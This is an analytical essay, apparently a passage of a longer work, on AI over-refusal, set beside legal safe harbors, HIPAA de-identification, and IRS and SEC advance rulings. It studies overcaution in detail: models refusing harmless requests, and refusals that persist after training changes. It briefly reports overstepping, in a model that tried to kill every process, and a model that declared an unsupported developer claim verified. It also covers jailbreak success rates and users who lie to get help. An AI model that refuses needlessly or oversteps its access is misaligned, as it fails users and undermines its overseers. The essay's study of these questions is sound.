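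A model can also keep refusing after the scoring that taught it to refuse has changed. Kim and Kumar sampled eight responses to each request. If a model answers a certain kind of harmless question 1% of the time, there is about an 8% chance that at least one of eight responses is an answer. The other 92% of the time, all eight are refusals, so training has no answer to reward, however large the new penalty for refusing. A lawyer who hears that the law has changed can give different advice the same afternoon, but a model's developer may first have to supply examples of good answers.

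So penalties in training affect refusals through the training examples and how closely a new request resembles them. The formula should predict a model's behavior best on kinds of requests that were common in training, and worst on rare ones, such as a specialist's question about an obscure toxin.

### What the developer stands to lose

The people who set these penalties have their own reasons to be cautious. US states sued OpenAI in 2026 over harms they attribute to its models. A user who receives a needless refusal has no obvious legal claim, while victims of false copyright notices have at least a weak one under section 512(f).

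A developer can be too cautious even if it pays for only part of the harm its model causes. Suppose a harmful answer does $99 of damage and a needless refusal costs the user $1, so that the model should refuse when the chance of harm is above 1%. If the company expects to pay for a tenth of the damage, a harmful answer costs it $9.90. If it loses 5 cents of business when it turns a user away, its own best threshold is 0.05/(0.05 + 9.90), or about 0.5%. This threshold is too low because the company bears a tenth of the cost of harm but only a twentieth of the cost of refusing. With strong competition, the loss from each refusal might be 50 cents, and the threshold would rise to nearly 5%, so the model would answer some requests it should refuse.

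Lawsuits might therefore make models safer, more evasive or both, depending on how the company responds. A company that fears liability can spend more on telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it can increase C, which is cheaper. A bare refusal isn't always safe for the company. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should respond to requests about self-harm with empathy while still declining to describe methods, because someone in danger may need more than an apology. Mu and colleagues found that some annotators favored answers giving a US suicide hotline number, which would have been useless to people in other countries.

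### When one answer could be catastrophic

A very low threshold for refusing is easiest to defend for subjects like biological weapons. Suppose a model receives a million detailed questions about a dangerous virus, and answering them all would enable one person to kill 10,000 people. Refusing them all might waste $100 of each researcher's time, or $100 million in total. At $10 million per life, the deaths would cost $100 billion, a thousand times as much, so refusing is better even though 999,999 of the refusals would be mistaken.

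The argument's weakness is that its answer depends on a guess, since nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance. The killer might also find the information elsewhere, in which case refusing achieves little, and some of the researchers may be working on a vaccine. These doubts would have to reduce the benefit of refusing a thousandfold before answering everything became the better policy, so they are a stronger reason to look for ways to give known researchers access than to drop the restriction.

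Ordinary reward training works poorly for such a low threshold. If graders wrongly punish 1% of harmless answers and b is 1, any C above 99 makes refusing every harmless request the best strategy. A penalty of a million would overwhelm everything else the model learned. OpenAI's reward, which multiplies safety by helpfulness, has the opposite limitation. Its lowest score is zero, so it can't penalize instructions for making a plague more than a useless reply. It therefore makes sense to handle catastrophic subjects separately, with filters or narrow rules, and to keep moderate penalties for everything else.

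Partial answers can reduce the helpfulness lost to this caution. Yuan and colleagues tested 620 requests related to biological risks, including some harmless ones. In their controlled comparison, safe completions matched refusal training on safety and were about half a point more helpful on the four-point scale. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, which differ in more than safety training. Of the answers that were still unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. That is a large improvement, but where one answer could be catastrophic, even a few harmful answers may justify adding a separate filter, despite the false refusals it causes.

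## Safe harbors and explicit permission lists

Lawmakers can also reduce excess caution without changing the penalty, by promising not to apply it to certain conduct. This promise is called a safe harbor. It differs from a rule because the standard still applies to all other conduct. If a state replaces a ban on "unreasonable speed" with a limit of 55 miles an hour, a driver doing 56 has broken the law. If the state keeps the ban but promises not to punish anyone driving below 45, a driver doing 50 is no worse off than before, since a court may still find that speed reasonable.

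How much a harbor helps depends on where it ends. When the legal limit is uncertain by a standard deviation of 0.02, Calfee and Craswell's railroad runs an 8.1% risk of fire, although 10% would be best for society. Suppose the state promises that the railroad will owe nothing up to some level of risk, and leaves the law above that level as it was. The same formulas then give these choices:

| Risk the harbor protects | Risk the railroad chooses | Expected profit |
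|---|---|---|
| No harbor | 8.1% | $115,000 |
| Up to 6.5% | 8.1% | $115,000 |
| Up to 7.5% | 7.5% | $122,000 |
| Up to 10% | 10% | $150,000 |
| Up to 12% | 12% | $168,000 |

A harbor at 10% removes the overcompliance, and one at 12% is too generous. A harbor at 7.5% makes the railroad more cautious than it was with no harbor, because it values the certainty of paying nothing more than the extra trains. The railroad ignores a harbor at 6.5% unless courts start to treat everything outside the harbor as unlawful, in which case it retreats to 6.5%.

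### The list of identifiers in health privacy law

The US health privacy rules issued under HIPAA, a 1996 law, contain an unusually exact safe harbor. Hospitals and insurers may share patient records freely once the records no longer identify anyone. A hospital can meet this standard by hiring an expert who finds that the risk of identifying a patient is "very small". It can instead use the safe harbor and delete 18 kinds of identifiers, including names, email addresses, Social Security numbers and full-face photographs.

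Suppose a hospital treated a 93-year-old woman from Yellowstone National Park on March 3, 2026. It can keep her sex, diagnosis and treatment, but it has to shorten the date to 2026 and give her age as 90 or older. It could normally keep the first three digits of her ZIP code, but no more than 20,000 people live in the area covered by those digits, so it has to replace them with 000. Even this harbor isn't exact, because the hospital loses its protection if it actually knows that the remaining details could identify her, as they might if the record described her as a former president of the state university.

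Records stripped in this way are fairly safe. Kathleen Benitez and Bradley Malin estimated in 2010 that between 0.01% and 0.25% of a state's population could be uniquely identified from them. The figure was 10% to 60% for records that keep full birth dates and ZIP codes. Hospitals may share those fuller records for research only under an agreement that limits their use.

It is harder to say whether the list changed what hospitals do. It probably encouraged some sharing, because it gives a hospital without a statistician an easy way to be certain that it is complying. But the safe harbor took effect at the same time as the restrictions it softens, so comparing hospitals before and after would measure the combined effect of both.

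### Doctors who follow guidelines

Some safe harbors depend on a condition that people can dispute. In the 1990s, a Maine program let doctors in a few specialties, including obstetrics and emergency medicine, defend themselves against malpractice claims by showing they had followed an official guideline. One guideline covered when an emergency doctor could skip a neck X-ray after an injury. Patients could not use the guidelines against doctors who had joined the program, so joining carried little legal risk.

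State officials later found no measurable effect on claims, settlements or insurance premiums. In 2014, Allen Kachalia and coauthors reviewed 266 past malpractice claims in Oregon and judged that a safe harbor for following guidelines would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in about 1% of them. Often no guideline covered the patient's problem, or one did and the doctor had not followed it.

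Neither result measures the number of needless tests doctors ordered, which this kind of safe harbor is supposed to reduce. In Frakes and Gruber's military study, complete immunity from lawsuits cut spending on hospital stays by only 5%, so a defense that covers a few conditions, and that a doctor may have to prove in court, would presumably save less.

Doctors do respond to what the law treats as good care. Michael Frakes found in 2013 that when states began judging doctors by national rather than local custom, the gap between local and national practice narrowed by 30% to 50%. Maine's program was therefore probably weak because of its conditions, since a doctor still had to predict whether a jury would agree that the patient fit the guideline. Web hosts respond strongly to their conditional immunity from copyright claims, but they only have to take the material down, which is easy to do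 and to prove.

### Effects outside the harbor

Real organizations behave like the railroad that retreats to 7.5%. A hospital could hire an expert and release the week of each admission, which would help anyone tracking an epidemic. But deleting everything on the list is cheaper and avoids disputes, so hospitals remove useful dates even when they pose very little risk.

People can also come to treat conduct outside a safe harbor as forbidden. In 1976, groups of publishers, authors and educators agreed on how much a teacher could safely copy for a class, such as an article of fewer than 2,500 words. The agreement described these amounts as the minimum that fair use allows, not the maximum. But many universities adopted them as limits, and in 1996 a federal appeals court cited them in ruling against a Michigan copy shop. Another appeals court rejected this approach in 2014 and required each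 use to be judged separately, but by then many professors had followed the numbers for decades. Texas's training slides for doctors create the same risk for the chronic conditions they leave out.

Lists also go out of date. The HIPAA list dates from 2000, before cheap genetic sequencing, and doesn't name DNA, although its catch-all for unique characteristics may cover it. In 2013 Melissa Gymrek and coauthors identified nearly 50 people from anonymous genomes that researchers had posted online. They used genealogy websites to infer surnames from the Y chromosome, then narrowed the search by age and state, which the HIPAA list usually allows a hospital to keep in de-identified records.

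Finally, people with bad intentions can shape their conduct to fit a safe harbor. US securities law protects executives who sell shares under a plan they made before they had inside information. Alan Jagolinzer found in 2009 that sales under such plans tended to come just before bad news and did better than sales by colleagues who had no plan. Some executives seem to have adopted a plan when they already expected trouble, or canceled one when they expected good news. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission required executives to wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan and trading under it. The wait makes abuse harder but also makes the safe harbor less useful to honest executives.

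### Permissions in behavior specifications

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models that refusing has downsides. OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) instructs a model never to refuse "unless required to do so by the chain of command", meaning the ranked instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be exceptionally helpful while being honest, thoughtful and caring about the world. Anthropic considers unhelpfulness "never trivially 'safe'" and the risks of overcaution as real as the risks of harm.

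Only a few passages in either document are safe harbors:

| Passage | Kind |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: translating, summarizing or reformatting text that the user supplies | Safe harbor |
| OpenAI: refusing only where the chain of command requires it | Clearer threshold |
| OpenAI: giving out a mayor's office number but not her personal one | Clearer threshold |
| OpenAI: gore in contexts "where sensitive content is appropriate" | Advice on judgment |
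| OpenAI: insults, which a user can switch on by asking for a "roast" | Safe harbor, once requested |
| Anthropic: relaxing a default for an operator with a plausible business reason | Conditional safe harbor |
| Anthropic: declining some tasks even if one user in a million would do harm | Clearer threshold |
| Anthropic: treating overcaution as a real risk | Advice on judgment |

(An operator, which OpenAI calls a developer, is a business that builds a product on the model.)

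OpenAI's permission to transform text is the closest equivalent to the HIPAA list. It applies even when the output would otherwise be disallowed, so a model can turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. OpenAI reasons that reformatting adds little danger when users already have the text, and that many simpler tools could do the same job. The permission does not allow a model to fill in missing steps or correct dangerous instructions, and it never covers sexual content involving minors.

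Anthropic relies more on judgment. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and to choose the best response to all of them. Claude may then help with a low-risk task even if most of the people asking mean harm. This expresses the refusal threshold in words and accounts for the severity of the harm, but Claude has to estimate the numbers. One reason Anthropic avoids narrow rules is that they could teach Claude to protect itself at the person's expense, like a doctor who orders a useless scan to prevent a lawsuit. If Anthropic trained Claude to recommend professional help even when that didn't serve the person, Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that "cares more about covering myself" than about meeting people's needs.

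Anthropic asks Claude to examine operators' requests to unlock a behavior more closely than requests to be more careful. This is sensible, because a false claim of permission can do more damage than a false request for caution, but it also means that an operator with an honest need may have to explain it well. OpenAI's rules also favor caution, because the model "should default to inaction" when two of the highest-ranking principles conflict. Several permissions have that rank, including the one for transforming text, so if one of them conflicts with an equally high prohibition and nothing else settles the matter, the model holds back.

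Both companies use pairs of examples to mark a boundary. Under OpenAI's document, a model should calculate the volume of "a spherical bomb" when a user just asks for it, but not when the user wants to buy enough explosives to fill one. Anthropic would have Claude explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who wants to kill their sister with it. These pairs teach a model to attend to stated intent instead of alarming words, but they are easy cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly criticizes many of the examples OpenAI added in October 2026, because he considers their answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

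According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that revision reorganized the document around five values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz found the absolute limits unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same. OpenAI also adjusted some default behaviors, so individual permissions from the 2025 version may have changed.

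OpenAI can update its permissions far more easily than a government can. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, and the October revision brought the total to five. The HIPAA list, by contrast, has kept the same 18 categories since 2000. But an update doesn't automatically reach models already in use. OpenAI tells each model to follow the version it was trained on and ignore later ones.

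OpenAI also accepts that people will exploit some permissions. A model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could pose as a shopkeeper. OpenAI regards this as misuse by the person, which it would address by acting against the account. It is stricter about political persuasion aimed at a particular kind of voter. If a 41-year-old father asks a model to change his own vote, he gets only general arguments, because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be its target. The difference makes sense if tailored propaganda is the more serious harm, but the father loses a tailored answer because other people might lie.

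A permission is harder to fake when it is given to a person instead of a type of request. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* describes GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a life sciences model that OpenAI began offering in October 2026 only to organizations and users it has approved. A thief can imitate a shopkeeper's question more easily than a laboratory's approval. The drawback is that legitimate researchers can't use the model until OpenAI approves them.

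### Experiments with written policies

Several experiments have given models written policies and measured both kinds of error, but they seldom isolate the effect of the permissions. Mrinank Sharma and coauthors at Anthropic (2025) trained filters on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects. The list allowed recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. On 10,000 artificial attempts to trick the model, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests on claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points.

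If one request in 10,000 is an attack of this kind, the filters would prevent about 0.8 harmful answers for every 38 needless refusals they cause. They are worth having if a harmful answer is at least 47 times as bad as a needless refusal, which is surely true of chemical weapons. But the study compared a model with and without the filters, so it doesn't show how many needless refusals the list of allowed subjects prevented. Anthropic's later revision of its biology filter doesn't isolate the effect of the written policy either, because the company changed the training examples at the same time.

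Melody Guan and coauthors at OpenAI (2024) taught reasoning models the text of the company's safety policies and trained them to consult it in their reasoning before answering. The resulting model, o1, resisted attacks better than the older GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests, but the two models differ in much more than training on the policy. OpenAI's o3, which had similar training, still refused the question about lighting a firework compound when the wording sounded suspicious.

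Jingyu Zhang and coauthors (2024) came closer to testing permissions alone. They added a description of what a particular customer allows to the prompt. For example, a game studio might accept some kinds of violence. They then tried requests that the description permitted, forbade or partly permitted. Ordinary models did not follow the description reliably. After training on many such descriptions, the models gave far more helpful answers within the permitted area, with a smaller increase in forbidden answers. Written permissions therefore seem to work best on models trained to use them.

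Even a long policy leaves many cases open. Jifan Zhang and coauthors (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set one principle against another and found over 70,000 on which leading models responded very differently. OpenAI's models broke the Model Spec much more often on these requests. Some of them exposed contradictions or gaps in the specifications. A permission that covered one of those gaps would help more than another easy example.

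### Whether models treat the unlisted as forbidden

A model might make the same mistake as the universities and treat a list of permissions as complete. OpenAI's text guards against this by listing what is forbidden and allowing the rest. But OpenAI teaches the opposite inference for developers' instructions. If a developer describes a model as an agent for a recipe app and a user asks for sports news, the model should steer the user back to cooking, even though the developer didn't forbid talking about sports. A model therefore has to learn that a developer's list of purposes may be a limit and that a list of examples from OpenAI usually isn't.

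No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether permissions make models refuse more of what the list leaves out. A good test would start with a vague policy, such as a ban on "medical advice that could cause serious harm", and 60 types of harmless medical requests that a model sometimes refuses. The experimenters would pick half of the types at random and list them as permitted. They would compare four versions of the prompt:

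1. The vague policy alone.
2. The policy with irrelevant text as long as the list.
3. The policy with the list.
4. The policy with the list and a sentence explaining that other requests may be equally acceptable.

The main result would be how much refusals of the unlisted harmless requests differ between the second and third versions. Random selection matters because people writing a real list would tend to include the safest requests, which a model already refuses less often. The test should also include harmful requests, some disguised as listed ones, to measure how easily people can exploit the list. The fourth version would show whether one sentence prevents the mistake.

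Suppose a model refuses 20% of harmless requests without a permission list, and with the list it refuses 5% of the listed ones and 30% of the others. The list then reduces overall refusals only if listed requests make up more than 40% of the harmless requests people make. A test set consisting mostly of listed requests would show fewer refusals even if most real users were refused more often.

A permission list could have different effects in a prompt and in training. A model that reads the list in its prompt may treat omissions as deliberate, much as a lawyer would, and refuse unlisted requests. Training on examples of permitted requests might instead make the model more willing to answer unlisted ones, because what it learns from one request can carry over to similar requests, as it did in the experiments by Xue and colleagues. To compare the two, experimenters could put the list in one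 copy's prompt, fine-tune a second copy on helpful answers to the listed requests without including the list in its prompt, and test both on the same unlisted requests.

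## Rulings, no-action letters and clarifying questions before acting

A safe harbor covers only the cases its drafters thought of. Someone whose case isn't covered can ask the authority before acting. The authority's answer is called an advance ruling, and how well it protects the person who asked depends on whom it binds.

A private letter ruling from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) binds the IRS toward only one taxpayer, so another company with the same plan can't rely on it. A no-action letter is weaker. An agency's staff say they won't recommend enforcement if someone goes ahead as described, but the letter doesn't bind the courts, and people harmed by the conduct may still sue. A declaratory judgment is a court's decision about what the law requires of two parties in dispute, and it binds both.

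Courts are a poor source of advance answers because they are slow and reject hypothetical questions. Kate Cox, for example, had to leave Texas for an abortion before the state's Supreme Court ruled on her case.

### One request for a tax ruling

A company that wants to split off its trucking division and can't tell whether its shareholders will owe tax can ask the IRS for a ruling. The procedure for 2026, published in the *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025), requires the company to send the complete facts, the contracts, the legal authorities for and against its view, and a statement under penalty of perjury. According to the accounting firm RSM, the fee is $43,700, or as little as $3,450 for some small organizations. The IRS doesn't rule on alternative plans, so the company has to choose one before applying.

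Someone from the IRS contacts the company within 21 days, and the company can have one conference. Near the end of the process, the IRS tells the company its conclusion. If the answer is unfavorable, the company may withdraw its request, but the IRS notifies the official who would examine the company's tax return. If the answer is favorable, that official gets a copy of the ruling, and the company can rely on it as long as its facts were accurate and it carries out the plan as described. The IRS can later revoke a mistaken ruling, but generally only for the future.

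Givati (2009) reported in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* that IRS rulings rarely took less than 90 days and that complex or novel ones could take up to a year. The IRS issued 5,782 rulings in 1981 but only 1,436 in 2007. Taxpayers still faced plenty of uncertainty in 2007, when they filed 30,869 tax cases in court and 79,479 appeals within the IRS.

### Why taxpayers seldom ask

The fee can't fully explain the low numbers, because the IRS issued only 3,920 rulings in 1989, when it charged no more than $600. Givati argues that taxpayers avoid asking because it draws attention. The IRS was auditing about 1% of returns, but it examines every transaction a taxpayer submits for a ruling.

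Suppose the trucking company would save $1 million under its reading of the law, and there is a 50% chance the IRS would reject that reading. The company's expected loss is 1% × 50% × $1 million, or $5,000, if it says nothing, and $500,000 plus the fee if it asks.

The IRS audits some large corporations every year, but Givati argues that they also have reasons not to request rulings. An auditor may overlook a doubtful item that a ruling request would reveal. The specialists who write rulings make fewer mistakes than local auditors, and a company benefits from mistakes because it can appeal the unfavorable ones and keep the rest. The IRS also publishes its rulings with the names removed, so other taxpayers can ask for the same treatment. Audits stay private, so the IRS is more reluctant to be generous in a ruling than in an audit. A company that has already acted can't drop its plan, so the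 IRS must either accept the company's position or risk a court decision that costs it revenue in later cases.

A ruling protects a taxpayer from penalties, but Givati thinks that people with a defensible reading of tax law seldom face any. His argument therefore applies best where enforcement is light. The hospital in Fayetteville, by contrast, feared a felony prosecution and would have gained a great deal from a binding answer, though one that took 90 days would have been useless to Emily Waldorf.

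Rulings also favor those who can pay, because a fee of $43,700 is trivial for a multinational but a serious expense for a family firm. *AICPA Urges IRS To Create Lower Private Ruling Fee Class* (Glover, 2025) reports that the American Institute of CPAs asked the IRS in December 2025 for a lower fee for S corporations, whose profits are taxed on their owners' returns. Another complaint is secrecy. The IRS kept its rulings private until it lost two lawsuits in the 1970s. The campaign group Tax Justice Network asks whether publishing rulings is enough to prevent abuse or whether governments should abolish them. But if Givati is right, publishing rulings makes the IRS less willing to give favorable answers.

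### Changes at US agencies in 2025 and 2026

The IRS office that writes the rulings lost nearly 13% of its staff in 2025, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025). The clearest recent figures are for advance pricing agreements, which settle how related companies in different countries may price their dealings with each other. An original application costs $121,600. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Advance Pricing Agreement Backlog Grew After Departures* (2026) reported that the IRS completed 110 agreements in 2025, down from 142 the year before, as the program's staff fell from 126 to 108. Applications rose from 169 to 178 and the median wait grew from 33.5 months to 41.6, according to RegFollower, so some companies evidently value certainty enough to wait more than three years for it.

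The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) went further and stopped answering one kind of request. US companies must normally put shareholders' proposals to a vote, but they can exclude some, such as those that interfere with ordinary business. Companies used to ask SEC staff for a no-action letter before excluding a proposal (Mayer Brown, 2026). In November 2025 the staff stopped reviewing nearly all of these requests. They still sent a letter of no objection if the company or its lawyer stated that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, but they didn't check the statement. In August 2026 the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) ended those letters too.

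Morrison (2026), in *2026 No-Action and Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Season in Review*, compared the seasons before and after the first change:

| | 2025 season | 2026 season |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals submitted | 864 | 726 |
| Share that companies challenged | 39% | 30% |
| No-action letters tracked | 355 | 227 |
| Proposals excluded | 192 | 174 |
| Share excluded | 22% | 24% |

Holt, Purcell and Zagoroff (2026), in *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions*, conclude that companies were reluctant to exclude proposals without the SEC's backing. That is what one would expect if clearance reduces caution. But part of the drop in exclusion notices came from one shareholder, whose proposals drew 44 notices in 2025 and who submitted none in 2026. The number of exclusions per 100 letters also rose, from about 54 to 77. Ending the staff's reviews had apparently removed both reassurance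 for companies with good grounds for exclusion and a check that stopped some with weak grounds.

Companies became choosier about whom they challenged. The share of notices aimed at asset managers, pension funds and mission-driven investors fell by more than half, while the share aimed at John Chevedden, an individual who files many proposals, nearly doubled. Institutions can afford to sue, and New York City pension funds sued AT&T and won a vote on their proposal in a settlement. Morrison counted six such lawsuits in the season, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026).

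### Whom a model can ask

A language model that is unsure about a request can ask the user a question, follow the operator's instructions, consult a written policy, or pause and refer the decision to a person. The OpenAI model that tried to kill every process it could, for example, might have asked the person running the job which programs to stop. These sources of guidance differ in authority. An operator can permit things within limits the developer has set, so its instructions work a little like a ruling that covers one product. Users can speak for their own wishes and property but can't consent for anyone else, so no answer from a user would settle whether the model may help them find a stranger's home address.

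Consulting a written policy costs nobody any time, but more detailed instructions don't necessarily improve a model's judgment. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models standing instructions at three levels of detail. The vaguest named only a priority, such as safety. The next level stated when the priority applied, and the most detailed also said what to do in case of doubt. To separate accuracy from caution, they calculated

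d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily. For example, a model that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of zero. If it refused 80% and 4% instead, d′ would hardly change, but c would rise to 0.45.

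More detailed instructions lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 and left d′ almost unchanged, so the models became more willing to refuse but no better at choosing what to refuse. Instructing the models to ask about unclear requests increased clarifying questions from 32% to 47% of responses but didn't improve d′ either.

However, this is weak evidence against asking questions. Each test ended with the model's first response, so nobody answered its questions. A question about an unsafe request counted as a failure to refuse, which lowered d′ even if the model would have refused after receiving the answer. For most of the models, about three quarters of the test items concerned conflicting instructions rather than harmful requests.

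### What a user's answer is worth

Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested what happens after users explain themselves. They took 398 requests that sound harmful and gave each an innocent purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and later mentions a marketing course. Another language model played the users in 5,970 conversations with 14 models. Software then checked how much of the information the user legitimately needed had appeared in the answers, and whether any answer was harmful. Three of the models show the range:

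| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed information in first answer | 20% | 31% | 31% |
| By the end, if the user explained | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| By the end, if the user did not explain | 29% | 43% | 50% |
| Harmful first answers | 8% | 4% | 9% |
| Conversations with a harmful answer, if the user explained | 12% | 22% | 65% |

When users explained their requests, models gave a lot of useful help they had first withheld. Complaining without explaining made the next answer less useful. *AOR-Bench*, a 2026 test of models that take spoken requests, also found that adding background information reduced over-refusal. Harmful answers increased partly because longer conversations gave each model more chances to produce one. Average harmfulness also rose when users didn't explain, but by less than when they did.

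Every simulated user was honest, so the experiment doesn't directly test people who lie about their purpose. But a model has only the text to go on, and a liar who typed the same explanation would have received the same answers, so the last row is a rough guide to what liars could get. By that measure, a false explanation would have got fairly little from Claude Haiku 4.5 and a great deal from Qwen3-Next. The users also volunteered their explanations, so the results show how models use such information but not how well they ask for it.

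How much a believable answer to a clarifying question should lower a model's estimate of the risk depends on how many malicious users lie convincingly. A question with an obvious right answer won't stop a determined person. Suppose that one in ten people who send a certain request means harm, and that every honest user gives a believable purpose. If every malicious user does too, the chance that a user who gives a believable purpose means harm is still 10%. It falls to about 5% if half of the malicious users do, and to about 1% if only one in ten does.

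A question can still help by narrowing the answer. The marketing student needs to know how a parody account labels itself and imitates a celebrity's tone. That information is of little use to a fraudster who wants to pass as the real person, so the model doesn't have to decide whether the user is telling the truth. It should not try to verify identities through conversation. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), every system rejected an unsupported claim to be its developer, but a model that then wrote its own test for the user could declare the claim verified.

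### The cost of stopping to ask

Clarifying questions take users' time and can also change how carefully they read the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering. Some answers broke a stated requirement, for instance by proposing to install a lock in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

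People who had answered questions spent less time reading each response than the others did (55 seconds versus 81) and about 21 seconds less evaluating it. They accepted more of the correct answers unchanged (76% versus 61%), but also more of the faulty ones (52% versus 39%). They were more likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about.

These times don't include answering the questions. If the two questions took less than about 46 seconds to answer, people saved time overall, but some of the saving came from checking less. The study didn't involve dangerous requests, so it provides no evidence about false refusals. It does suggest a problem for AI agents that ask for approval before acting, because people who feel that an agent has understood them may approve a mistake. A question that takes 20 seconds to answer can also hold up an overnight job for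 eight hours if the job's owner is asleep.

Referring decisions to the developer's staff would give more authoritative answers, but it is practical for only a small fraction of requests. If a service with a million requests a day referred 1% of them, and each took two minutes to review, the reviews would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 people working eight hours each. Referral makes more sense when an agent is about to delete a customer's database than when a user asks about household chemicals.

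### Access by application

A developer can also clear users in advance instead of judging each request. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, for example, can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Anthropic's Fable 5.2. An approved laboratory doesn't have to justify each question about a virus.

Approved access resembles a tax ruling more closely than a clarifying question does, because the company that grants access also sets the safeguards. Givati's main reason for not requesting a ruling is that a taxpayer who says nothing will probably escape an audit. That reason doesn't apply to a biologist considering approved access, who gains nothing by not applying because Fable's filters check everyone.

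Delay and expense are still drawbacks. Suppose an application takes ten hours and each blocked request wastes five minutes. Applying then saves time overall only if it prevents more than 120 blocked requests. A busy laboratory might reach that number in a month, but a retired virologist might never reach it. An independent researcher may also have no organization to apply through. Because approval covers an institution, the developer has to trust the institution to control which employees use the model.

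### A reply that doesn't bind the grader

Clarifying questions differ from rulings in who answers them. The IRS would collect the disputed tax, so its ruling removes the risk that made the taxpayer hesitate. A user who answers "I'm a nurse" has no power over how the developer scores the model's reply, and a grader may still judge that reply harmful during training.

Existing graders differ on this. The grader in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) accepts a clarifying question as an appropriate response to an ambiguous request. But it marks an answer unsafe if the content would be harmful under the worse interpretation, so an innocent purpose wouldn't excuse detailed instructions that a burglar could use. For OpenAI's work on safe completions, Yuan and colleagues had software classify the user's intent as benign, unclear or malicious from the conversation, so a user's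 explanation can count as evidence of intent but doesn't prove it. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that standard evaluations often score clarifying questions as refusals, and a model trained on such scores would gain little by asking.

A developer could train a model to give more weight to users' replies to its clarifying questions by grading each answer on what the model had good reason to believe at the time. Tax rulings already work this way. A taxpayer who misstates the facts loses the ruling's protection, and nobody blames the official who relied on them. The developer would hold a lying user responsible, for example by closing the account, and wouldn't penalize the model for a reasonable mistake. Training would have to include many users who lie, or the model would learn to accept any excuse. On subjects where a single mistake could be catastrophic, the model shouldn't rely on a user's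 word, however plausible, and the developer would need to check who is asking.
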